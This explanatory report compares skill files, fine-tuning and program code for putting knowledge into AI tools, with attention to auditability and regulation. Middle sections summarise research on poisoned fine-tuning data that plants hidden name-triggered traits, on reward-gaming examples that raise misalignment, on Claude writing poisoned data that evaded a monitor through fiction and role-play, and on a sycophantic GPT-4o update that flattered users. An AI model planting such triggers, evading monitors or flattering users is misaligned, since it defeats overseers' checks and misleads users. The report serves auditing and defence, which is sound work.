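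Suppose a model follows a skill file's instruction to recommend half the usual dose if the patient's kidney function is below the limit on the drug's label. If the doctor's screen displays the patient's test result, the limit, and the relevant passage of the label, the doctor can check the recommendation in a minute without knowing anything about the model. If the screen displays only "give half the usual dose", the doctor has nothing to check it against, even though an auditor could find the rule in the skill file on the company's server. The condition is about whether the doctor can review the recommendation at the time of the decision, so a file the doctor never sees doesn't help meet it.

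A fine-tuned model could meet the condition in the same way, by displaying the result, the limit and the passage, but its developer would find the logic harder to describe. However, a developer with a skill file can describe only the logic it wrote, and the vendor may not disclose what data it trained the model on.

If software falls outside the exemption and is a device that needs the FDA's authorization, its manufacturer normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer obtain authorization for certain changes in advance. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA finalized its guidance on using them for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance calls for a plan with three parts: a description of the planned modifications, the methods for developing,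 testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

For the dosing tool, the plan might cover updates to the limit whenever the drug's label changes. The protocol might require the manufacturer to run 300 fixed patient cases after each update and release it only if every dose is correct. A skill file makes the first part easy because the manufacturer can mark the line it expects to change. The other two parts require tests and medical judgment. A retraining plan can satisfy the same three parts if the modifications are specific enough for the manufacturer to test. Neither plan lets a manufacturer turn the dosing tool into one that diagnoses kidney disease, because the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

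### When a change makes a firm a "provider" in the EU

The EU AI Act assigns most duties to a system's provider, which is the firm that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A firm that only uses a system is a deployer and has fewer duties. The heaviest requirements apply to high-risk systems. These include systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness, systems that help courts research and apply the law, and AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess. The covenant tool assesses companies, so it would fall outside the credit category. A law firm's tool for drafting client advice would normally fall outside the court category.

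Under Article 25, a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on the system, making a substantial modification to it, or changing the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The last of these routes can apply even when a firm has only written a skill file. Suppose a bank licenses a general-purpose assistant, and an employee writes a skill file that has it score individual loan applicants. Even if the file is only a page long and the weights are unchanged, the bank has given the assistant a high-risk purpose and could take on a provider's duties, including risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. Fine-tuning the same assistant to write in the bank's house style, by contrast, would not change its purpose.

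A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in its original assessment of the system, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The definition isn't limited to changes in weights, so an edit to an instruction file can qualify. If a bank bought a credit-scoring system and added an instruction to mark down applicants who change jobs often, the edit might well affect the system's accuracy or its treatment of particular groups. If the provider had planned for customers to set that factor and had tested the range of settings, the same edit would not be a substantial modification.

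Modifying the weights of a general-purpose model, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic supply, can make a firm the provider of a new model under a separate set of EU rules. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 give an indicative threshold for this, which is met when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A bank's fine-tuning job comes nowhere near this. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. Take a model with 100 billion weights, and fifty examples of 1,000 tokens each that the vendor runs through it three times:

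6 × 100,000,000,000 × 150,000 = 9 × 10¹⁶ operations

If training the original took 10²⁵ operations, a third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, or 37 million times as much. A skill file involves no training, so it can't meet the test. In practice, neither method would make a bank the provider of a general-purpose model, but either could make it the provider of a high-risk system.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply a year later, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them. Under the new timetable, they apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in the listed areas, such as credit and the courts, so a bank that writes a scoring file today has about a year before the duties apply. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028.

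### The evidence, rule by rule

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Evidence demanded | What a file supplies | What a file does not supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, US banks; not enforceable, and generative AI is outside it | By analogy: independent challenge, and adjustments that the bank has documented, justified and evaluated | The wording of the adjustment and its history | Test results, an independent reviewer, the vendor's development data |
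| OCC examiner framework; no duties for banks | Purpose, limits, permitted actions and points for human review, updated after material changes | A place to state purpose and limits | Proof that the system stayed within them |
| Regulation B, US lenders; in force | The actual principal reasons for refusing credit | The reason that should have applied | The reason that decided the case |
| Guideline E-23, Canada; from May 1, 2027 | Inventory, risk rating, independent review, monitoring | A description of the part that the firm wrote | An account of how the vendor's model behaves |
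| FINRA and federal securities rules; in force | Supervisory procedures, approvals, stored communications | The instructions behind a communication | The communication itself and a person's review of it |
| State conduct rules for lawyers, as ABA Opinion 512 reads them; state rules binding, opinion advisory | Understanding of the tool, verified output, client consent where needed, supervision | Instructions that can omit client facts | Verification of a particular document |
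| FDA guidance on decision support; revised January 2026 | A basis for each recommendation that the clinician can review | The rule and its source, if the screen displays them | The vendor's training data, or any basis that the clinician never sees |
| FDA change control plans; available now | Planned changes, a test protocol, an assessment of benefits and risks | The exact line that will change | The tests and the medical judgment |
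| EU AI Act, high-risk systems; from December 2027 or August 2028 under the agreed delay | Risk management, technical documentation, logs, human oversight | Part of the documentation, and a record of any change of purpose | Logs, test results, and exemption from a provider's duties |

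## What can be checked when the weights are changed

Fine-tuning leaves no instruction for an auditor to read, but a careful bank can still provide the training examples and their sources, the settings of the training job, the identifier of the resulting model, and the model's answers from before and after training. These records can show quite well what the bank did, but they are much weaker evidence of what the model learned.

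### The records of a fine-tuning job

If a bank fine-tunes a model on fifty loan reviews that should all leave one-off gains out of earnings, an auditor can read all fifty in a day or so and trace each one to the analyst who wrote it. If six date from before March 3, when the bank's policy still counted one-off gains, the bank has trained the model on two conflicting rules. The auditor can also ask whether a credit officer signed off on the reviews, and whether they contain customer data that the bank shouldn't have sent to a vendor.

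The training settings, which include the base model and the number of passes through the examples, take only a few lines to record. The new model's identifier specifies which model the bank approved, but whether the vendor's service is running that model on a given day has to be checked separately.

The bank's most useful record is probably a comparison of the base model's and the fine-tuned model's answers on the same 200 test loans. For the borrower with net debt of 84 million and a one-off gain of 2 million, the fine-tuned model should report a ratio of 3.65 and a breach, whatever the base model reported. Some of the test loans should have no one-off gains, to check whether the training damaged something that used to work, such as converting euros to dollars.

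Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, sometimes makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this effect with three safeguards that a bank could copy to make such comparisons more careful. It includes a control, which is a second model trained in the same way on harmless data, and questions from outside the subject of the training. It also measures general ability, so that a loss of ability isn't mistaken for bad behavior. The bank's control might be a model trained on fifty reviews of borrowers with no one-off gains. If both models start approving risky loans, the one-off gains aren't the cause.

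The bank can repeat the comparison only while the vendor keeps both models running. OpenAI scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, for removal on October 23, 2026. An auditor who wants to rerun a decision one of these models made in September now has to rely on whatever the bank saved. The vendor's tools are a poor place to keep those records, because OpenAI's Evals platform, which customers used to build and run tests, was due to shut down on November 30.

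### Checking that the provider ran the job as agreed

Most of these records come from the company that did the training, and a customer may have reasons to doubt them. Computing time for training is expensive, so a provider could save money by skipping part of the work or using a cheaper base model, and still deliver a plausible model.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, propose a way to check without repeating the whole job:

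1. Before training starts, the customer and the provider fix the dataset, the base model and the settings.
2. Training proceeds in many small steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly. The provider records every step and regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a complete copy of the state of the training.
3. At the end, the provider seals the records with a hash, a short code computed from their contents. Any later edit would produce a different code.
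4. Only then does the auditor draw a random selection of steps.
5. For each selected step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, reruns the training up to that point, and compares the result with the record.

The order of sealing and drawing matters, because a provider that knew which steps the auditor would pick could do only those properly.

If the training has *N* steps, *k* of them are bad, and the auditor checks *s* steps at random, the chance of picking at least one bad step is

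P = 1 − C(N − k, s) ÷ C(N, s)

where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose *s* steps out of *N*. With 200 steps and 10 checks, the chance is 5% if one step is bad, about 23% if five are, and about 41% if ten are. The true chance of catching the provider can be higher, since a rerun also covers the steps between the checkpoint and the selected step. Still, ten checks won't reliably expose a provider that cheats rarely.

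Xia and colleagues direct more of the checks at steps that look odd in the provider's own records, for example because the weights changed unusually far. This worked when they altered the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Nine of 15 altered steps looked odd, and in two such tests the method cut the time for a complete audit by 49% and 67% compared with purely random checks. It worked badly for skipped steps, of which only 1 in 15 looked odd. When none did, the audit took 38% longer than a random one. The researchers also chose the number of checks knowing which steps they had altered, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

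The method can establish that the selected steps ran as recorded, but not that the agreed training data was good. If six of the fifty loan reviews contain the old rule, a perfect replay will confirm that the provider trained the model on the old rule, as agreed. Xia and colleagues exclude harmful data in the agreed dataset from their threat model, along with collusion between the provider and the auditor.

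The auditor also needs access to the weights, the checkpoints and the training data. A vendor of commercial models is unlikely to share its weights, so the method suits a firm that hires a contractor to fine-tune an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights). A customer of OpenAI's service would have to rely on OpenAI's account of the fine-tuning.

### Why reading the examples isn't enough

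Suppose the training ran exactly as agreed and an auditor has read every example. Several rules can still fit the same examples, as the fifty loan reviews showed. A worse problem is that the examples may teach the model something that doesn't appear in them at all.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers. Each request came from a user called Michael, and the researchers discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. The model trained on the mixture answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the prompt mentioned Michael, and none if it didn't.

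The data contained no German words, so reading it could not have revealed the German. Testing the 5,000 suspect lists on their own would also have missed it. Training on those lists alone for as many steps produced no German either, so longer training wasn't the cause. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the examples.

The proposed explanation is that the number task and the name Michael always occur together in the suspect lists, so training could tie German to either one. It tends to tie German to the task, which is the larger feature. Ordinary questions don't involve number lists, so the German doesn't appear. The clean lists contain the task without Michael and without any trace of the German instruction, which rules out the task and leaves the name as the feature linked to German.

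They put this into a simple formula for the share of the trait that the model picks up:

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here *p* is the number of poisoned examples (those that carry the unwanted trait), *n* is the number of clean ones, and *q* runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists tying the trait to the task and to the name. Clarke and colleagues use 50 and 1,500 as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones,

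L = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 30) = 0.03

and with 100,000 clean examples of exactly the same kind,

L = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) = 0.76

The second figure is close to the experiment's 72%, but that isn't evidence for the formula, because the researchers picked the constants. The formula also doesn't explain why another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean ones.

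What happened with German, which is harmless, also happened with worse behavior. The team trained Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming the way its work is graded, each with an instruction to do so. When the model was trained on only those examples, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways nobody had asked for. When the gaming examples made up only a fifth of the data and the rest was clean, this rose to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction the rate stayed at about 4.5%, so a tester using normal instructions would have missed the increase.

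These were small open-weight models, and the researchers poisoned the data on purpose. A bank could conceivably create similar data by accident. Suppose one regional office begins every loan review with its name, and its analysts share a bad habit. Clean reviews from the other offices might then help the model associate the habit with that name. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardizing such marks of origin before mixing data from different sources, though they haven't tested this. It would also be sensible for the bank to approve the final mixture, since approving one batch of examples in January and another in February doesn't cover the two combined.

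Software that screens training data has similar limits. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi et al., 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic. Researchers asked Claude to write training examples that would make a small research model misaligned and still get past a monitor much like the ones the company uses in production. Claude could practice against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behavior in fiction and role-play.

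The researchers call the game deliberately one-sided. The monitor is one of several defenses, and the company never deployed the resulting models. A bank's loan reviews don't come from someone with unlimited attempts at beating a screen, so the bank's risk is presumably much lower. But passing the screen means only that it found none of the problems it was built to detect. The problem also doesn't require an attacker, since *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports misalignment after training on well-behaved examples.

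### Auditing the data and both models together

An auditor who has the fine-tuning examples, the base model and the fine-tuned model can check them against each other. If a phrase in the examples looks strange, the auditor can ask both models a question based on it and compare their answers to see whether the phrase matters. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent do this work. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4 with a set of tools, ended each audit by giving the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

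The team prepared thirteen fine-tuned versions of OpenAI models. Eight came from attacks in the research literature meant to make a model help with harmful requests. All eight attacks got past content moderation of the training data, and several produced models that behaved well until a user phrased a request in a particular way. The other five versions were harmless, including one trained on Kashmiri text and one on protein data. The agent audited each version 20 times with each set of tools, more than 1,400 audits in total. The table shows the share of attack audits the agent flagged at thresholds that allowed false alarms in 1% or 5% of audits of the harmless versions.

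| What the agent could do | Flagged at 1% false alarms | Flagged at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Question both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Run a standard test of harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Read the training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Read the examples and question both models | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus a test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole dataset and running code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

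The best result comes from 260 audits, 160 of which were of attacks. The agent flagged about 90 of those 160, or 56.2%. It caught every attack at least once and could often explain how the attack worked. When one attack had trained the model to converse in a cipher, the agent learned the cipher from the examples, asked a harmful question in it, and decoded the answer.

The figures for 1% false alarms are imprecise because each row includes only 100 audits of harmless models, so 1% is a single audit. With every tool except the ability to run code, the agent caught only 4.2% at that level but 59.5% at the 5% level. One or two harmless models with very high scores could account for the whole difference, so the right-hand column is more reliable.

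Even at face value, a 56.2% detection rate is only modestly reassuring. Of every 1,000 malicious jobs, 438 would pass the audit, as would 990 of every 1,000 harmless ones, so a pass cuts the odds that a job was malicious by a little more than half. Egler and colleagues conclude that attackers could still evade the agent often. When the agent read the examples and questioned the models, a single audit caught 5.6% of attacks with no false alarms. Having a second-level agent review ten separate audits before giving a verdict raised that to 49.4%.

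Some of the false alarms had a basis. The model trained on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse a harmful request, although its answers weren't very useful. Ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, so a bank should include some harmful requests in the tests it runs before and after fine-tuning, even for a model that only reviews loans.

The agent was looking for dangerous behavior, so a model that had learned to exclude only profits on property sales would have scored close to zero.

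### Finding a fault by questioning the model

To find that kind of mistake, an auditor has to try many inputs and work out the rule from the outputs. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested how well a language model can do this for a much simpler system. They trained small networks to predict whether a patient with a brain hemorrhage would die within a month. The patients were simulated, so the researchers knew exactly what each network should have learned. In some networks they planted an extra relationship, such as a risk that rose when a certain laboratory value exceeded 6, and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find it.

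When Astra could only read the list of weights, it found the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights, but in only four of six on networks with 3,457. With a tool for running calculations, it found the relationship in every attempt, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. When the tool hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions, Astra still found the relationship in all 12 attempts, and it raised no false alarms in six attempts on networks with nothing planted.

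In another test, the researchers trained a network on records that left out some deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. Astra identified the affected group in all six attempts when it had the calculation tool. A well-designed script matched the study's four other GPT models on this audit, so a hospital might not need a language model for the job.

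This is encouraging for a firm that can question its fine-tuned model but can't see the weights. Egler and colleagues' agent caught almost nothing by questioning alone, but it had far more possible inputs to search. A clinical network takes at most 20 numbers, which a program can vary one at a time, while a language model accepts any text, and an attack can stay inactive until the input contains a phrase that nobody would think to type.

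The covenant test falls somewhere in between. An auditor could describe the borrower's 2 million gain in thirty different ways, such as the sale of an office, an insurance payout, a tax refund or a legal settlement. A ratio of 3.65 means the model subtracted the gain, and 3.36 means it didn't. After thirty answers the auditor would have a fair idea of which kinds of gain the model subtracts, which the fifty training examples couldn't show. But the auditor couldn't rule out that the model treats gains differently for borrowers whose files begin with a certain office's name.

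### A fault that OpenAI's tests missed

A vendor with far more resources than a bank can miss a fault when it changes a model's weights. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery, and OpenAI released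 the model because of the positive results.

OpenAI had the training data, the weights, and both versions of the model, which is all the access an auditor might ask for, but it had no test for the right thing. A bank could make the same mistake on a smaller scale if it fine-tunes a model on its analysts' favorite answers, or if it writes a skill file and tests only the ratios.

OpenAI withdrew the new version fairly smoothly. It first edited the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem, and then restored the previous version over about a day. A bank could similarly switch its requests from a faulty fine-tuned model back to the base model, if the vendor still offers it. Reversibility is therefore a smaller advantage of instruction files than it may seem.

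### Which commercial models customers can still fine-tune

Many firms are losing the choice between instruction files and fine-tuning because OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. Customers who can still start jobs have few models to choose from. In May 2026, a customer listed the available models in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum. The list included only variants of GPT-4.1 for training on examples and only o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model by scoring its answers. OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano for shutdown on October 23. If the list was complete, that leaves GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both released in April 2025.

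OpenAI recommends that customers whose fine-tuned models it removed in October use newer base models, such as GPT-5.5 in place of a fine-tuned GPT-4. A firm that follows this advice will need another use for its fifty loan reviews, perhaps as worked examples in a skill file.

Other vendors have also offered fine-tuning, though often for older or smaller models. In 2025, Egler and colleagues cited services from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's service, available through Amazon's cloud, was for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model of a generation released in early 2024. Google's cloud let customers tune several Gemini 2.5 models in 2025. A firm considering fine-tuning should get the vendor to confirm in writing which current models can be tuned and how long they will remain available, since a six-month validation is a poor investment if the model will be retired in a year.

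The remaining option is to fine-tune an open-weight model such as Qwen or Gemma. The firm then holds the weights, can keep the same version for as long as it likes, and can have an auditor rerun the training. But it gives up the vendor's strongest models and must run the system itself.

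## Deciding what belongs in a file, in program code or in the weights

A firm can use different methods for different parts of the same system. The covenant tool needs a definition of earnings, a method for calculating ratios, the covenant limit and the bank's preferred memo style. Each of these can go in a skill file, in program code or, if the vendor allows it, in the weights. The choice determines what an auditor can check later, so the bank should make it for each item before anyone writes a file.

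### Five questions about each piece of knowledge

1. Must an error be impossible, or is it enough that errors are rare? If one mistake would be unacceptable and a program can test for it, the rule belongs in code.
2. Can an expert write it down? A definition can go in a file. If experts can only point to good examples, training on those examples becomes more attractive.
3. How often does it change? A credit officer can edit a line of text in a minute, although someone still has to review and test the edit. Changing what a fine-tuned model has learned takes new examples and another training job.
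4. How many requests will there be? The model rereads a skill file each time it loads it, and the firm pays for that text on every request.
5. Does the vendor permit fine-tuning, on a model that will still be running next year?

The answers can conflict. A limit that changes every month is convenient to keep in a file, but if the bank can't tolerate a single misapplied limit, it should put the limit in code instead.

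### What skill files add to accuracy

Two benchmarks measure how much skill files help, with very different results. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its files and tools. Each combination ran 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without skill files that people had chosen for each task. Ordinary code marked the answers. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without the files to 50.5% with them.

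An earlier version of the benchmark gave a gain of 16.2 points. The tasks have since changed, so the difference doesn't show that files have improved. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) counts only 79 tasks in common between the current 87 and an earlier set of 86.

Pass rates rose for every combination, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. On the nine tasks in finance and economics, the rate rose from 19.1% to 33.3%, so the models still failed two-thirds of the time. Files of compact or standard length raised pass rates by about 20 points, but the most exhaustive files raised them by only 0.7 points, so a bank that pastes its whole credit manual into a skill file may gain almost nothing.

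The average probably overstates what a firm would gain. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which the files made no measurable difference, which raises the average. They also supplied files that suited each task. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that most of the evidence for skills comes from such hand-picked files, whereas a model in everyday use has to choose from whatever library a firm has installed.

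Files that the models wrote for themselves did worse. In the earlier version, they gave no benefit on average. In the current one, they lowered the pass rate by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points on the three combinations Li and colleagues tested. Sometimes the model never opened the files it had written, and sometimes their content was wrong but stated with confidence. In ASDA, a model also wrote the financial files, and these did raise accuracy, but that model had hundreds of questions with correct answers to work from.

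*SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills for software engineering and found almost no gain. A language model wrote ten tasks for each skill from its content. Each skill was loaded by name, so triggering couldn't fail. The average share of checks passed rose from 76.6% to 76.9%. Four skills helped, two did harm, and 92 had no statistically significant effect. In an earlier version, 39 of 49 skills brought no measurable improvement. Ten tasks are too few to detect a small benefit from any one skill, but the average gain over all 3,920 comparisons was also close to zero.

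The models already did well on these tasks without help, which may explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks. The most helpful skill led the models to use a standard library for reading a program's settings. Without the skill, half the runs left the library out and often failed the checks. So a file seems worth including when it supplies something the model would otherwise omit. A page on how to read a balance sheet probably doesn't qualify, but a bank's own definition of earnings is a good candidate because no vendor's model could contain it.

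A model can also follow the file instead of the request. One of Han and colleagues' tasks required new files in a folder named "ci". The skill's template for that kind of file had a different folder in its first line, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used that folder. The model had passed all 16 checks without the skill but failed 14 with it. In the covenant file, a worked example based on December accounts might lead the model to look for December figures when the borrower's year ends in June.

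When Han and colleagues ran the same model in two harnesses, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one and hurt in the other. Some of these reversals must be noise, because most effects were tiny and each test ran once. Still, a published score for a skill is weak evidence about how the skill will work in a bank's own system.

### Where fine-tuning has the advantage

Vendors recommend fine-tuning mainly for controlling format and style and for repetitive sorting. Google Cloud suggests it for strict output formats, classification, pulling names and figures out of text, and a particular style or tone. It advises customers to start with written prompts and turn to fine-tuning if errors persist. In 2024, Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* said a small tuned model could replace a larger one at lower cost and produce reports in a consistent format. Tessl, a software company, quotes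 OpenAI's 2025 advice that tuned models better understand an industry's terminology and style.

These companies were selling what they recommended, and a bank can't tell from their advice how much accuracy it would gain on covenants. But in the uses they suggest, the same pattern recurs in hundreds of examples, anyone can recognize a good answer, and a single mistake does little harm. A memo's layout meets these conditions, but the definition of earnings doesn't, because several rules can fit the same fifty loan reviews.

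Fine-tuning can also save money, since a tuned model needs shorter instructions. Li and colleagues put the median public instruction file at about 1,200 tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, rereading such a file for 10,000 requests a month costs

1,200 × 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = $12

and for 50 million requests it costs $60,000. A bank that tests a few thousand covenants a quarter would save nothing worth having. A payments company that sorts 50 million transactions a month might save a good deal, depending on what the vendor charges for running the tuned model.

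A bank can decide between a file and fine-tuning for its own work by running the same 200 test loans through the base model, the base model with the file, and the fine-tuned model, and comparing verdicts, formatting errors and cost. It should also test the vendor's newest model with the file, because the models open to fine-tuning are often old. In the *ASDA* experiments (Yim, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a newer model without files beat an older one that had them, so a fine-tuned old model may well do worse than a new one that hasn't been fine-tuned. Yim, Tan and colleagues also object that fine-tuning produces "model-locked expertise", which a firm has to train again whenever it changes the base model, whereas it can at least try an existing file on the new model straight away.

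The vendor's rules may determine the choice between a file, program code and the weights. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on January 6, 2027. On January 14, it will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, apparently its last tunable models, along with every tuned version of them. A customer that tunes GPT-4.1 on December 5, 2026 can use the tuned model for 40 days, unless it can arrange dedicated capacity with OpenAI.

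Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers more models to tune, but few are recent. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Claude 3 Haiku as the only Anthropic model that customers could tune, alongside Amazon's own models and Meta's Llama models. Once AWS moves a model to "Legacy" status, customers can't start new tuning jobs on it.

Google offers a newer base model for fine-tuning, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses in its examples. The guide recommends at least 100 to 500 training examples, so the bank's fifty loan reviews would be too few. A firm that prefers an open-weight model no longer has to run its own hardware, because AWS added hosted reinforcement fine-tuning for Qwen and OpenAI's open-weight models in February 2026.

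### Why a hard limit belongs in code

Written instructions and fine-tuning only make errors less likely. If a model applies the 3.5 limit correctly 999 times in 1,000, a bank that runs 5,000 covenant tests a year should expect about five wrong verdicts, and it won't know which ones are wrong. A validator script that compares the ratio with 3.5 will get all 5,000 comparisons right if the code is correct and always runs.

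Bako, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills*, describe a system at Airbnb that uses a script in this way. The model, Claude Opus 4.7, works from a skill file and helps customer-support staff:

1. It reads a support case and searches a guide to 2,881 internal articles.
2. It opens the relevant articles and drafts step-by-step guidance.
3. It attaches up to 15 supporting quotations, which must match the articles word for word.
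4. It submits the result to a script, which looks for each quotation in the article cited and refuses to save the output if one is missing.

The script requires an exact match, except for differences in spacing and in punctuation characters, such as a curly apostrophe in place of a straight one. In a test on 132 real cases, all 1,769 saved quotations passed. The script rejects invented quotations even if the model doesn't follow an instruction to quote exactly.

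Bako and colleagues did not log how often the script rejected something. It may have stopped hundreds of invented quotations or none. An auditor would want the number of rejections, since a sudden rise could be an early sign that the model had changed.

The guarantee is also narrow. In 22 of the 132 cases, the quotations were genuine but didn't contain enough to reconstruct the procedure that experienced staff had approved. In most of these cases, the articles left out a necessary step that experienced staff knew. Yet a language model used as a judge rated the guidance as matching the approved version in 131 cases. So the guidance was sometimes correct but supported by incomplete evidence, and a bank's reviewer might reasonably refuse to accept it.

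The system took about 90 seconds per case, compared with 8 or 9 for the company's existing assistant. That delay is usually acceptable for a loan review but not for a card payment. Bako and colleagues recommend the system only where staff can wait and a person reviews every case.

### Code that must run and code the model may adapt

Putting a script in the skill folder doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. The covenant file's third instruction is to run ratio.py, but the model might do the division itself and get it wrong. *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) similarly notes that the model may adapt code written into a SKILL.md file, treat it as guidance or ignore it, unless the surrounding software forces the code to run exactly as written.

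One alternative is to store the procedure as a notebook, a document that mixes text with blocks of code and keeps each block's output next to it. Each step has a written procedure and may also have code, with an automatic check before and after. If the checks pass, the code's result is used; otherwise, the model follows the written procedure. The notebook records which code ran, what it produced and whether the checks passed, so an auditor doesn't have to rely on the model's own description of what it did.

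After a step written as text has run successfully enough times, the system proposes turning it into code and adopts the code only if it passes a further test. If the code keeps needing repairs, the step goes back to being text. On 258 difficult website tasks, the mixed version succeeded 38.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for a text-only version and 31.0% for a code-only version. The advantage is modest, at roughly 99 tasks against 86 and 80. Without the checks, the success rate fell to 32.6%, and the share of working tasks that later updates broke rose from 3.3% to 18.6%.

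A model can reasonably fall back on written instructions when a script fails because a website has moved a button, but not when the script checks a lending limit. If the covenant script stops because the earnings figure is missing, the system should send the case to a person, because a model following written instructions could estimate the figure and report a pass. The bank's own software should therefore run the script after the model has finished, in a step that the model can't skip or edit.

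The script also needs its figures in a form it can read. In *CaveAgent* (Ran, Wan and colleagues, 2026), the model works inside a running Python program and stores its results there as named values. A bank's checking script could then read the earnings figure directly instead of extracting it from a paragraph.

### Placing the parts of the covenant test

With these points in mind, the bank can divide up the work of its covenant tool. The skill file keeps the definition of a one-off gain and tells the model to list every such gain, with the amount and the exact passage in the accounts. The bank's software then checks that each passage occurs in the accounts and runs something like this:

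```
LIMIT = 3.5

def test_covenant(net_debt, reported_earnings, one_off_gains):
    earnings = reported_earnings - sum(one_off_gains)
    if earnings <= 0:
        return "refer to a credit officer"
    if net_debt / earnings > LIMIT:
        return "breach"
    return "pass"
```

For the earlier borrower with net debt of 84 million and a one-off gain of 2 million, the code returns "breach" every time.

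The line about earnings of zero or less covers a case the original file missed. If the borrower had lost 10 million, the ratio would be 84 ÷ −10 = −8.4. That is below 3.5, so a company with no earnings would pass under a literal reading of the instructions. A model might still reject the company, but code without that line would always pass it. However, an auditor can find the gap by reading eight lines of code or testing a negative number, and a programmer's fix will then apply every time the code runs.

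The subtraction now happens in code, so the bank has to delete the instruction to use earnings "minus any one-off gains" from the file. If it stayed, the model might subtract the 2 million and the code would subtract it again. Earnings would then come out at 21 million instead of 23 million, and the ratio at 4.00 instead of 3.65.

The model still decides which items are one-off, because borrowers describe them in too many ways for a simple program to recognize, and it can still miss some. Suppose a borrower has net debt of 78 million, and the model finds the 2 million gain but misses another of 1 million in a footnote. The code computes 78 ÷ 23 = 3.39 and returns "pass", when the correct ratio is 78 ÷ 22 = 3.55, a breach. The result is wrong even though every quotation is genuine and the code's arithmetic is correct. If borrowers sent their accounts as structured data with one-off items already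 labeled, the bank could move this step into code as well.

House style can go in the file or in the weights. The file is the better place to start, since an editor can write down most of the rules and a style mistake won't harm a borrower. Fine-tuning is worth considering if the bank produces a very large number of memos and has hundreds of good ones to train on. The bank would then have to repeat its covenant tests, because training on memos could also change how the model identifies one-off gains, though not the limit, which is in the code.

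| Piece of knowledge | Where it goes | What an auditor can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a one-off gain | Skill file | The wording on any date, and the model's list of gains against the accounts | Why the model classified an item as it did |
| Subtraction, division and the 3.5 limit | Code that the bank's software always runs | Every line, and the verdict for any set of figures | Whether the model supplied the right figures |
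| The rule that quotations must be exact | Code that the bank's software always runs | That each quotation occurs in the accounts | Whether the quotations cover every gain |
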